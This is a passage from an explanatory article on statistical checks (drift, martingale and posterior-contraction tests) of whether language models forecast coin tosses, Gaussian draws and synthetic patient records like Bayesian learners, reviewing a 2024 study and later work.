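where $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the $i$-th generated point on path $j$. This is the mean of $g$ over the first half minus its mean over the second half, averaged over the paths. If a path of eight tosses runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, its halves have means of 0.25 and 0.75, and it contributes −0.5. A negative average means that heads become more frequent as the model goes on.

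For coin flips, $g(z)=z$ is enough because the probability of heads fully determines the forecast. A normal distribution can become wider or narrower without changing its mean, so for normally distributed data the researchers also use $g(z)=z^2$. Both functions could miss a change in the finer shape of the distribution, but the researchers accept this because they expect such a change to rarely matter in practice.

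The second check takes $g(z)=z$ and lets $h$ be the most recent generated point. The equation then implies that the average product of two points on a path does not depend on the distance between them. The statistic compares neighbours with points $k$ positions apart, where $k$ is at least two:

$$T_{2,k}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m-k-1}\Big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+1}-z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+k}\Big)\right].$$

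For coins, the product is 1 when both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. Its average for the uniform-prior coin is therefore 0.0987, as calculated earlier, however far apart the two tosses are.

The second check can detect violations that the first misses. Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of 0.308 on the first new toss, and on each later toss 0.377 after a head and 0.277 after a tail. Every position on the path then has a 0.308 probability of heads, so $T_1$ is zero on average. But a head raises the forecast for the next toss to 0.377 and the forecast for the toss after that only to 0.315, which violates the martingale property. Adjacent tosses are both heads with probability 0.116, compared with 0.097 for tosses two positions apart. With 200 paths of 25 tosses, this difference would put $T_2$ about four standard errors from zero.

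*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) develops betting martingales, which use a gambler's simulated winnings to detect when a data set is not exchangeable. They test the data, so they are different from the checks described here, which test a model's beliefs.

### The Bayesian reference

Even a perfect Bayesian would not score exactly zero, because 200 paths are a finite sample. To measure this noise, Falck and colleagues give an explicit Bayesian model the same observed points and draw 300 sets of $J$ paths from it. Each set yields one value of each statistic, and the middle 95 per cent of the 300 values forms an interval. If the language model's value lies outside the interval, they count it as a deviation. They call this a bootstrap confidence interval, although they sample from the Bayesian model instead of resampling the language model's own paths.

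The reference needs a prior, and the language model's prior is unknown, but the choice matters little. Every exchangeable model has an expected score of zero on both checks, so the prior affects only the width of the interval. For coins, the reference uses the uniform Beta(1,1) prior, and replacing it with the skewed Beta(1,11) changed the interval by about 0.0001. Even the concentrated Beta(100,100) prior from the earlier example would widen the interval for $T_1$ by only about 9 per cent. The choice matters even less with more data, because the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that, under regularity conditions (which exclude, for example, priors that rule out the true parameter), all Bayesian models with the same likelihood end up with nearly the same posterior. Falck and colleagues therefore read a clear deviation as evidence against every "reasonable" Bayesian model, not just the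 one they simulated.

A language model is not guaranteed to be exchangeable, so some deviation from zero is expected. The researchers judge how much is tolerable by its effect on the model's uncertainty. The epistemic variance of an exchangeable coin model, which equals the covariance of any two future tosses, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If the covariance changes by a comparable amount with the distance between the tosses, the model has no definite epistemic variance, so the deviations must be small compared with $1/n$. A consistent forecast of the mean requires only that the deviation in $T_1$ go to zero as $n$ grows.

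This argument determines the order of magnitude but not the constant. Falck and colleagues draw a band of width $0.1/n$ in their plots. For 50 observed tosses, the band has a width of 0.002, while the epistemic variance of the uniform-prior coin is 0.004. The band is rather wide, since a deviation of 0.002 would be half as large as the variance it is supposed to leave intact.

### How small a drift 200 paths can reveal

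The noise in $T_1$ can also be calculated directly. Suppose that a path consists of tosses of a coin with bias $\theta$. The mean of each half has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/(m/2)$, and the difference between the halves has twice that. Averaging over $J$ independent paths gives a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(T_1)=\sqrt{\frac{4\,\theta(1-\theta)}{J\,m}} .$$

A Bayesian's uncertainty about $\theta$ does not add to this, because both halves of a path share the same $\theta$, which cancels in the difference. The following table applies the formula to $\theta=0.3$ and $J=200$. Falck and colleagues do not report these figures.

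| | $m=25$ | $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of $T_1$ | 0.013 | 0.0065 |
| 95 per cent interval around zero | ±0.025 | ±0.013 |
| Difference between halves found four times in five | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| The same, as a steady change in the forecast per toss | 0.0029 | 0.00036 |
| The same, as a total change over the path | 0.073 | 0.036 |

With 25 generated tosses, the forecast would have to rise from 0.308 to about 0.38 for the test to be likely to detect it. With 100 tosses, a rise to about 0.34 is enough. The longer path halves the standard error and gives a steady drift four times as long to accumulate, so the smallest detectable drift per toss falls by a factor of eight. A model that passes at $m=n/2$ and fails at $m=2n$ may therefore have drifted at the same slow rate from the start, with too little total drift in the first 25 tosses to detect.

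For normal draws with $m=50$ and $J=200$, the standard error is 0.020 for $g(z)=z$. For $g(z)=z^2$ it is 0.049 when the true mean is −1, because the squares vary more. The patient records give weaker tests because there are only 80 paths, and Falck and colleagues separate the diagnoses of patients with and without a fever, which leaves about half the points on each path. The standard error is then a little over 0.02.

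These figures are large compared with the acceptable deviation. Estimating $T_1$ with a standard error of 0.001, half the width of the band for 50 observed tosses, would take 33,600 paths of 25 tosses or 8,400 paths of 100. The standard error of $T_2$ for $k=2$ is smaller, about 0.004 at $m=25$ and 0.002 at $m=100$, but 0.004 is already as large as the coin's entire epistemic variance. A pass therefore means that the test found no gross violation, but the deviations may still be too large for the model's uncertainty to have a consistent meaning.

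Much of the noise comes from recording whether each toss was heads instead of the probability the model gave to heads. A tester who can read the probabilities, as Kim and colleagues do for multiple-choice answers, can eliminate this part of the noise.

### What the checks let through

Because $T_1$ compares two halves, it is best at finding a drift that continues along the path. In the earlier example, the model gives heads a probability of 0.308 at toss 51 and 0.336 at toss 52. If the forecast then stays at 0.336, only one toss in the first half differs from the rest. At $m=25$ the halves differ by about 0.002, far less than one standard error. The test can therefore miss an abrupt change at the start of the path, even one larger than a slow drift that it would find.

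The test can also flag a forecaster that has no drift on average. The forecaster with a constant weight of 0.1, whose forecast eventually settles at 0 or 1, has the martingale property, so both statistics are zero on average. But its forecast varies much more along each path than a Bayesian's does, and the two halves of a single path can be very different. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, with $m=100$ and no paths removed, the standard error of its $T_1$ is about 0.015, which is 2.3 times the reference value. Its $T_1$ would therefore fall outside the reference interval about 40 per cent of the time.

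A value just outside the interval may therefore occur because the language model's paths vary more than the Bayesian reference's, rather than because they violate the martingale property. Estimating the standard error from the model's own paths would distinguish these two explanations. But the extra variability also matters if the aim is to decide whether the model resembles the reference.

Removing outlying paths also changes what the test detects. Falck and colleagues compute the mean absolute value of each path, which for coins is the share of heads, and discard any path whose mean lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) beyond either quartile. For the uniform-prior coin with $m=100$, the cut-offs are at about 10 and 52 per cent heads, and very few of the Bayesian's own paths fall outside them. The removal does not bias either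 check for an exchangeable model, because the share of heads does not depend on the order of the flips, but it can bias them for a model that has only the martingale property.

Suppose that 190 of 200 paths behave perfectly and the other ten produce only heads from the halfway point on. Those ten would shift $T_1$ by −0.035, more than five standard errors. However, about 65 per cent of their tosses are heads, so the rule removes them and the result no longer shows the violation. The removal is deliberate, since the researchers were looking for a general tendency rather than occasional breakdowns. But the martingale property concerns the average over all paths, including the rare bad ones, and someone who uses a model to simulate missing data will get those paths too. Publishing the statistics with and without the removal, along with the number of paths removed, would show how much the removal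 changes the result.

### Many comparisons

Each interval covers 95 per cent of the reference values, so an ideal Bayesian model would fall outside about one interval in twenty. The coin experiment has 18 settings (three biases, three values of $n$ and two path lengths), which gives 36 comparisons per language model with one version of each check. An ideal Bayesian model would fail about two of these by chance, and if the comparisons were independent, it would fail at least one with probability 0.84. A single point outside its interval is therefore weak evidence that a language model is not Bayesian.

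The usual remedy is to use a stricter threshold for each comparison. Dividing the 5 per cent error rate by 36 would require a deviation of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2. Three hundred simulated sets are too few to estimate such an extreme cut-off, but a normal approximation or a larger simulation would work. Without this adjustment, the evidence has to come from deviations of many standard errors, or from deviations that have the same sign across many settings.

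*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) turned the martingale check into a formal hypothesis test. The researchers used small transformers trained on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, rather than a general-purpose language model. The networks predicted both the next choice and its payoff, so they could generate their own continuations. For each type of problem and each way of collecting the data, the researchers fixed one starting history and generated 5,000 continuations from it. They then read the exact probability of each choice at the end of every continuation and used Hotelling's test to check whether the average change from the starting probabilities was zero. This test handles several averages at once and estimates their noise from the continuations, so it requires no reference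 model.

They ran 80 such tests on each of two networks at the 5 per cent level. One network failed all 80 and the other failed 78, with many p-values below $10^{-300}$. Chance cannot explain these results, even allowing for the number of tests.

Greater precision makes a rejection harder to interpret, because with a large enough sample the test will reject the martingale property for any drift that is not exactly zero. Chen and colleagues note that a related test, of exact equality, may reject trivially, however small the discrepancy. In the coin experiment, 5,000 paths of 100 tosses would reduce the standard error of $T_1$ to 0.0013. A difference of 0.005 between the halves, which is less than one standard error with 200 paths, would then be almost four. The p-value cannot show whether such a difference matters, so the results need to include the size of the drift as well.

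## Results on coin tosses, Gaussian draws and synthetic patient records

Falck and colleagues applied both checks to six language models released from 2020 to 2023: Meta's Llama-2-7B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3, which the paper labels 2.7B and 170B by parameter count. Newer models have since replaced all six. The researchers present most of their results as plots, and in the text they usually say only whether a value falls inside or outside the interval from the Bayesian reference.

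### Coin tosses

With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed inside the reference intervals on both checks, whether the true bias was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. GPT-4 was the main exception, with deviations at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Deviations were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. Results were similar for 20 and 100 observed tosses, where the models mostly passed on paths half as long as the data and failed more often on paths twice as long.

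Among OpenAI's larger models, the larger GPT-3 model did best, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, the most capable of the three. Falck and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, a later stage of training to follow requests, which only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had undergone.

GPT-4's failures on short paths would be weak evidence by themselves because there were so many comparisons. GPT-4 was also among the worst models in the other settings, which strengthens the evidence. However, it was the only model used through a chat interface, where the model replies to a message instead of continuing plain text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

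The smaller GPT-3 failed even on short paths. Falck and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because earlier work had shown that the model was poor at in-context learning. Its failure shows that not every model passes the short test, and that a model can fail simply because it is poor at in-context learning, without following some coherent but non-Bayesian rule. The models behaved much the same with random words in place of digits, so the coin results probably don't depend on how the models treat the characters 0 and 1.

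Some later summaries make these findings sound more uniform than they are. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a consistent, non-zero drift in models such as GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, especially on longer sequences. The drift was not consistent on short coin paths, where most models passed.

### A thousand generated tosses

Falck and colleagues also ran Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on much longer paths, with 100 observed and 1,000 generated tosses. They left out OpenAI's models because of limits in OpenAI's interface. The deviations were more severe than on the shorter paths, and $T_1$ was consistently large and negative, meaning that ones became more frequent as the models generated more tosses.

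The continual drift towards 1 does not fit a model that gradually forgets the data and returns to treating the coin as fair. Such a model would produce more ones after a record from the 0.3 coin and fewer after a record from the 0.7 coin. A prior that favours heads cannot explain the drift either, because a Bayesian's first forecast already includes the prior.

A small, constant error can produce the whole pattern across path lengths. Imagine a forecaster that usually predicts with the proportion of ones in the list so far, but on 5 per cent of tosses simply writes a 1. If the list has $N$ entries and a proportion $p$ of them are ones, the next toss is a 1 with probability $0.95p+0.05$, so the proportion rises on average by

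$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{N+1}.$$

Each extra 1 stays in the list and raises later forecasts. If 30 per cent of the $n$ observed tosses are ones, the average forecast after $i$ generated tosses is approximately

$$1-0.665\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)^{-0.05}.$$

The following table applies this formula to the path lengths in the experiments, with 200 paths each.

| Observed tosses | Generated tosses | Average forecast, start to end | Expected $T_1$ | Distance from zero in standard errors |
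|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.335 to 0.348 | −0.007 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.335 to 0.371 | −0.017 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.335 to 0.410 | −0.030 | 14 |

This forecaster would usually pass on the short paths, fail more often than not on the longer ones, and fail clearly on the longest, even though its error stays the same. The real models' results are therefore compatible with a small bias that is present from the first generated toss.

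The average also does not show how the drift is spread across paths. Every path might contain slightly too many ones, or a growing share of paths might fall into unbroken runs of ones while the rest do not drift. The rule for removing outlying paths catches such runs only when few paths have them, because many unusual paths widen the interquartile range that the rule uses. A plot of the share of ones on each path would distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters because a user could discard paths with obvious runs but could not easily correct a slight bias in every path.

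### Gaussian draws

For draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the reference model has a Gaussian prior on the mean, centred on zero with variance 100. This prior is almost flat over the range of the data, so the reference forecasts depend almost entirely on the observed draws.

The models did worse on Gaussian draws than on coin tosses. With a true mean of −1, 100 observed draws and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly from the reference. Most models had passed on coins when the generated paths were half as long as the data, as they were here. The ranking of the models also changed, since GPT-3.5 had done worse than the larger GPT-3 on coins. A model's result on one type of data therefore doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

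The true mean made a large difference to the results. With a mean of 0, the models often appeared to satisfy the martingale property on paths half as long as the data. Results for means of 1 and −1 were similar to each other.

Lower test sensitivity does not explain the passes at a mean of 0. For $g(z)=z$, the standard error of $T_1$ does not depend on the mean, and for $g(z)=z^2$ it falls from 0.049 at a mean of −1 to 0.028 at a mean of 0. When the mean is −1, most of the numbers have a minus sign, which adds a token, but this cannot fully explain the difference because a mean of 1 caused similar problems.

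One possible explanation is that the models' forecasts drift towards zero. This would change the average when the mean is −1 or 1 but not when it is 0, so a test at 0 would miss it. Falck and colleagues do not report this explanation, but one could test it by checking the signs of $T_1$. With $g(z)=z$, a drift towards zero makes $T_1$ negative when the mean is −1 and positive when it is 1. Whether or not this explanation is right, a pass at a mean of 0 is little evidence that the models would pass at other means.

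### A forecast that is too narrow

GPT-3.5 passed the checks at a mean of −1, but the numbers it generated were too close together. The prompt specified a variance of 1, and their variance was 0.711, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.680 to 0.742.

No Bayesian who accepts the stated variance can produce such numbers, whatever the prior on the mean. As with the coin, the variance of the next draw is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

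$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_{n+1}\mid Z_{1:n})=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z_{n+1}\mid\theta)\mid Z_{1:n}\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid Z_{1:n})=1+\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

The first part is exactly 1. The second part is the variance due to uncertainty about the mean, so it cannot be negative. For the reference model it is about 0.01 after 100 draws, which makes the total 1.01. A total of 0.711 would require the second part to be −0.289.

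Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, since the interval's half-width is 0.031 and the measured variance is about 18 standard errors below 1. The models saw and produced numbers with one decimal place, but rounding does not explain the gap either, because rounding true draws this way increases their variance by slightly less than 0.001.

The martingale checks missed this fault because they only compare positions on a path with one another. A forecaster that draws every number from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 0.711 has the same forecast at every position, so it satisfies the martingale property exactly. But it understates the uncertainty. Even if its draws are centred correctly, its 95 per cent interval would contain only about 90 per cent of new observations.

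A Bayesian who disregarded the stated variance and estimated it from the data might forecast a variance below 1 if the observed draws lay close together. Such a forecaster is also exchangeable, so the argument excludes only Bayesian models that use the likelihood given in the prompt. The sample variance of 100 draws from the stated distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a value near 0.71 would be unusual but possible. Falck and colleagues do not report the variance of the observed draws, which would help to tell whether GPT-3.5 was following an unusually narrow sample or producing output narrower than the data.

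Variances were also below 1 in many other cases, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian forecasts at other means and path lengths. A single narrow sample could not easily explain all of these results.

### Patient records

The third experiment tests whether similar problems appear when the data are words. The prompt introduces records of patients with a novel disease. Each record has a running number, an entry for fever and an entry for the diagnosis, with Y for yes and N for no. The model has to predict the next patient's diagnosis.

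Falck and colleagues generated patient records in which, on average, half of the patients have a fever. The disease occurs with probability 0.7 in patients with a fever and 0.3 in those without one. The model has to learn both rates, which it isn't told, from one list and use the right one for each patient. Because the disease is invented, the model has little medical knowledge to draw on.

Within each group, patients with a fever and patients without one, the diagnoses are tosses of a single biased coin, so the researchers could apply the coin checks to each group separately. Combining the groups could hide a serious failure. If a model gradually lost the connection between fever and disease, its disease rate might fall from 0.7 to 0.6 for patients with a fever and rise from 0.3 to 0.4 for the others. With equally sized groups, the overall rate would stay at 0.5, and only the separate checks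 would detect the change.

Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference, again on paths only half as long as the data. At either of the two sizes the paper gives for this experiment, the test is likely to detect a steady change in a rate along the path only if the change exceeds 0.1.

The results extend the coin findings to text, but only in a simple, artificial case. A record with two yes-or-no entries is much simpler than a real patient's notes, and a user would normally ask about a disease that appears in the model's training data. Falck and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it uses only small, synthetic data sets. They chose such data because building a Bayesian reference requires knowing how the data were generated. With ordinary text, a tester often would not even know whether the data points were exchangeable.

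### Coin tosses on newer models

Research on newer models has mostly examined how they respond to real tosses in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5, OLMoE and Mistral-7B. They read each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" directly and rescaled them to sum to 1. They did not have the models continue the list and check whether the average forecast changed, so their experiments include neither $T_1$ nor $T_2$.

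With no tosses in the prompt, every model gave heads too high a probability. Stating the bias in words, for example that the coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time, had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0 or 100 per cent.

Actual tosses changed the forecasts much more than descriptions did. For Llama-3.1-8B, three examples brought the forecast noticeably closer to the true bias, although a gap remained after 100. Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model usually had larger errors than the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly update as Bayesians would and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

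To examine the updating more closely, the researchers changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 tosses, from one with a 0.75 probability of heads to one with a 0.25 probability. A Bayesian who assumes a single coin ends with a forecast near one half, because about half of all the tosses are heads. The models' forecasts moved further towards the second coin's probability. To describe this, the researchers used a forecast of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are running counts of heads and tails, and multiplied both counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with a smaller value old tosses gradually lose their influence.

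After enough tosses, the total $\alpha+\beta$ approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rule becomes

$$\theta_{n+1}=\gamma\,\theta_n+(1-\gamma)\,Z_{n+1}.$$

This is the constant-weight rule discussed earlier, with $a=1-\gamma$. The table lists the fitted values of $\gamma$, along with the weight and approximate memory length each implies.

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Weight of the latest toss | Effective memory in tosses |
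|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.327 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.491 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.466 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.911 | 0.09 | 11.2 |

A memory of one to eleven tosses is very short for a list of 100, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. If Llama-3.1-8B followed its fitted rule on a coin with a constant bias of 0.3, its forecast would keep fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.12, however many tosses it was given. A Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 tosses, and this would keep shrinking with more tosses.

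Because the coin really did change, a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also give more weight to recent tosses, so the fit does not show that the models would discount older tosses of an unchanging coin. Mistral-7B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. With a weight of 0.31, one generated head after 15 heads in 50 tosses would raise its forecast by about 0.21, compared with 0.013 for the uniform-prior Bayesian, and its paths would soon become unbroken runs of heads or tails. Falck and colleagues, who told the model that the tosses were identically distributed, instead found that the spread of its short paths was fairly close to a Bayesian's. The discount therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the data.

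The fitted rule also cannot explain the drift in the 2024 experiments. It has the martingale property for every value of $\gamma$, so $T_1$ and $T_2$ would be zero on average if the models followed it exactly. But a forecast can track the rule closely and still be a few percentage points too high at every step. Such an error is hard to see on a plot of one sequence, because the forecast moves much more after each toss, but it accumulates over a long path of generated tosses. The finding that models broadly update like Bayesians is therefore compatible with a clear violation of the martingale property.

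*BayesBench* (2026) also supplies the tosses instead of having the model generate them. In one version, the user reports one toss per message, and the last message adds the total number of heads and tails before asking for a prediction. For an exchangeable model of the coin, these totals contain all the information relevant to the prediction. The language model could forecast well using only the totals, so a good forecast would not show that it can count the heads and tails itself.

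Two groups have come closer to the original test. Kim and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and found that its average probabilities drifted markedly over the first few answers. Their data are answers to a question rather than draws from a known distribution, so there is no unknown bias to learn. Jayasekera and colleagues generated martingale posteriors with Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and compared the total uncertainty from these simulations with the uncertainty they observed empirically. This comparison tests the uncertainty estimate but does not show the drift along each path.

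Nobody appears to have published $T_1$ or $T_2$ for a frontier model of 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is limited access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which Gupta and colleagues excluded because they could not read the probabilities they needed. They point out that sampling many replies instead would be expensive, and that a provider's caching or changes to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, could distort the results. The original checks require only generated text, so a tester could still run them on a closed model if the interface returned independent samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

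## Whether uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates

A model can pass both drift checks even if its uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The constant-weight rule, for example, averages zero on both, but its uncertainty about the coin never shrinks. Falck and colleagues therefore added a third check for whether the spread of a model's sample paths falls at the right rate as the prompt grows.

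### The rate a Bayesian must show

With a uniform prior and heads on half of $n$ tosses, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is $1/(4(n+3))$. This is 0.0047 after 50 tosses and 0.0012 after 200, so quadrupling the data cuts the variance to about a quarter and the standard deviation to about half. Statisticians use the term "posterior contraction" for this narrowing around the true value.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the rate for regular models, which are roughly those where the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameter and the prior gives weight to every value near the true one. With plenty of data, the posterior in such a model is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable), and its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. With $d$ parameters, the total variance is of order $d/n$,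 and no estimation method can improve on that order in the worst case. The box with two types of coin is not regular, because it allows only two biases, and its uncertainty falls exponentially.

A Bayesian's posterior variance must also match the size of the forecaster's errors. If $\bar\theta_n$ is the posterior mean after $n$ points, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid Z_{1:n})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-\bar\theta_n)^2\big],$$

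where both averages run over parameters drawn from the prior and data sets drawn from those parameters. The equality holds because, given the data, the true parameter has exactly the posterior distribution. For the uniform-prior coin, both sides equal $1/(6(n+2))$, or 0.0032 at $n=50$.

The equality can fail badly for a coin that the prior makes improbable. If a forecaster has a Beta(100,100) prior and the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time, then after 50 tosses the posterior variance is about 0.001, but the average squared error is about 0.026. Falck and colleagues accept this limitation. They use the equality to motivate their check, but compare only how fast the spread falls.

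### From sample paths to a spread

The exact martingale posterior requires simulated paths long enough for the forecast to settle. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), a statistics paper that does not involve language models, extends each path until there are ten times as many points in total, real and simulated, as there are real ones. This leaves about a tenth of the original variance unresolved. If the simulated paths were only half as long as the data, two thirds would remain.

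Language models drift on long paths, so Falck and colleagues kept $m=n/2$ and changed what they measured. Instead of waiting for the forecast to settle, they estimate the parameter from the generated points alone, by maximum likelihood. For a coin, the estimate $\hat\theta_m^{(j)}$ is the share of heads among the $m$ generated tosses on path $j$. The statistic is the interquartile range of these estimates:

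$$T_3=Q_{0.75}\big(\hat\theta_m^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta_m^{(J)}\big)-Q_{0.25}\big(\hat\theta_m^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta_m^{(J)}\big).$$

The share of heads varies between paths for two reasons. A Bayesian's paths behave as if each had its own coin, with a bias drawn from the posterior, and the tosses of that coin then vary by chance. The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_m\mid Z_{1:n})=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid Z_{1:n})}_{\text{posterior variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)\mid Z_{1:n}]}{m}}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

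Suppose 50 tosses give 25 heads and each path has 25 generated tosses. The posterior under the uniform prior is Beta(26,26), with a variance of 0.0047. Sampling noise adds 0.2453/25, or 0.0098, so the total variance is 0.0145 and the standard deviation is 0.121. The interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations, so $T_3$ is about 0.163.

For a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair, the posterior variance is zero and the noise is 0.25/25, or 0.01, so $T_3$ is about 0.135. That is more than four fifths of the Bayesian's score, even though this forecaster has no uncertainty about the coin.

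### What the rate can reveal

When $m=n/2$, the posterior variance is roughly $\theta(1-\theta)/n$ and the noise is roughly twice that. Both fall as $1/n$, so the certain forecaster's $T_3$ shrinks at the same rate as the Bayesian's. The table below shows this for four forecasters who have seen equal numbers of heads and tails. The figures use the normal approximation and do not come from Falck and colleagues.

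| Forecaster | $n=20$ | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | Fall from 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0.252 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 54% |
| Certain that the coin is fair | 0.213 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 55% |
| Counts each toss as half a toss | 0.277 | 0.184 | 0.132 | 52% |
| Never surer than after 20 tosses | 0.252 | 0.193 | 0.169 | 33% |

The last forecaster's beliefs do not narrow after the twentieth toss, but $T_3$ still falls by a third because longer paths contain less noise. A decline in $T_3$ is therefore weak evidence of learning. A decline that is too slow is much more informative, because noise from independent tosses shrinks at the expected rate, so something else must be keeping the paths apart. Falck and colleagues suggest that a model with a slow decline may be using its data inefficiently or may have no correct notion of epistemic uncertainty.

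The forecaster in the third row follows a fractional posterior, which Falck and colleagues use as a looser standard. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, whereas fractional updating first raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(\theta\mid Z_{1:n})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(Z_i\mid\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

For a coin, this counts every toss as a fraction $\alpha$ of a toss. With $\alpha=1/2$, 25 heads in 50 tosses turn the uniform prior into Beta(13.5,13.5) instead of Beta(26,26). The variance is then of order $d/(\alpha n)$, which is larger than the Bayesian variance but falls at the same rate. A language model that consistently used only half the information in its prompt would follow this curve, and its uncertainty would still have the right order of magnitude. A model whose uncertainty fell more slowly than $1/n$ would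 not fit the curve for any value of $\alpha$.

Dependence between successive tosses can also look like uncertainty about the coin. If a model produces heads and tails equally often but repeats its previous toss with probability 0.6, the streaks raise $T_3$ on paths of 25 tosses from 0.135 to about 0.164, almost exactly the Bayesian value. The second drift check would detect this dependence, because $T_2$ for tosses two positions apart would be about seven standard errors from zero. $T_3$ is therefore informative only about models that pass the other checks, and both checks could miss weaker streaks.

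The quartiles also move in steps, because the share of heads on a path of ten tosses is always a multiple of 0.1. The table's values for $n=20$ are 0.252 and 0.213, but both the Bayesian and the forecaster who is certain of a fair coin would usually score 0.2, so $T_3$ can hardly distinguish complete certainty from ordinary Bayesian uncertainty at that size. A score clearly below 0.2 would mean that the generated tosses were more evenly balanced than independent ones, which a narrow belief about the bias cannot explain by itself.

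A tester could avoid both the steps and the built-in noise by subtracting the noise. If $V$ is the variance of the share of heads across paths and $\bar p$ is its mean, then

$$\frac{mV-\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{m-1}$$

is the average covariance between two tosses on the same path. For an exchangeable model, this estimates the posterior variance itself. In the example above it gives 0.0047, and for the certain forecaster it gives zero. With 200 paths the standard error is about 0.0015, so one run would usually tell the two apart, and nine would do so easily.

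### Results for the models of the 2024 study

Falck and colleagues ran this check on a fair coin with $m=n/2$ because it was the only setting where all the models roughly satisfied the martingale property. They describe results for four models, not including GPT-4, which had deviated on the fair coin. For each model and number of observed tosses, they made nine runs and reported the median $T_3$.

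The spread fell more slowly than the Bayesian reference for both Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's spread was too small after few tosses, which made it overconfident, and too large after many. A strong prior could explain the early overconfidence, but it should also have kept the spread small throughout, so Falck and colleagues doubt that any single prior explains both results.

The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate, and they had also done best on the drift checks for coins. This agreement suggests that the ranking is real, although four models are too few to establish a general connection between the checks.

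For GPT-3, the medians make the match with the Bayesian reference look better than it was, because a median can be near the reference value while individual runs lie too far above and below it. The model's deviation is more evident in the paper's appendix, where Falck and colleagues compare the individual runs with 95 per cent intervals from the reference. Under the normal approximation, an estimate of $T_3$ from 200 paths has a standard error of about 8 per cent. The certain forecaster's score is only 17 per cent below the Bayesian's, so a single run distinguishes the two poorly and the median of nine runs does much better.

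These results are clear evidence against Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 being efficient Bayesian learners of a coin's bias. They are less informative about GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, which did better. The rate is nearly the same with no parameter uncertainty at all, so these two models could have come close to the Bayesian rate with much less parameter uncertainty than a Bayesian learner has. The height of the curve would help settle whether they did, but the text mainly describes its slope.

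### Measurements since 2024

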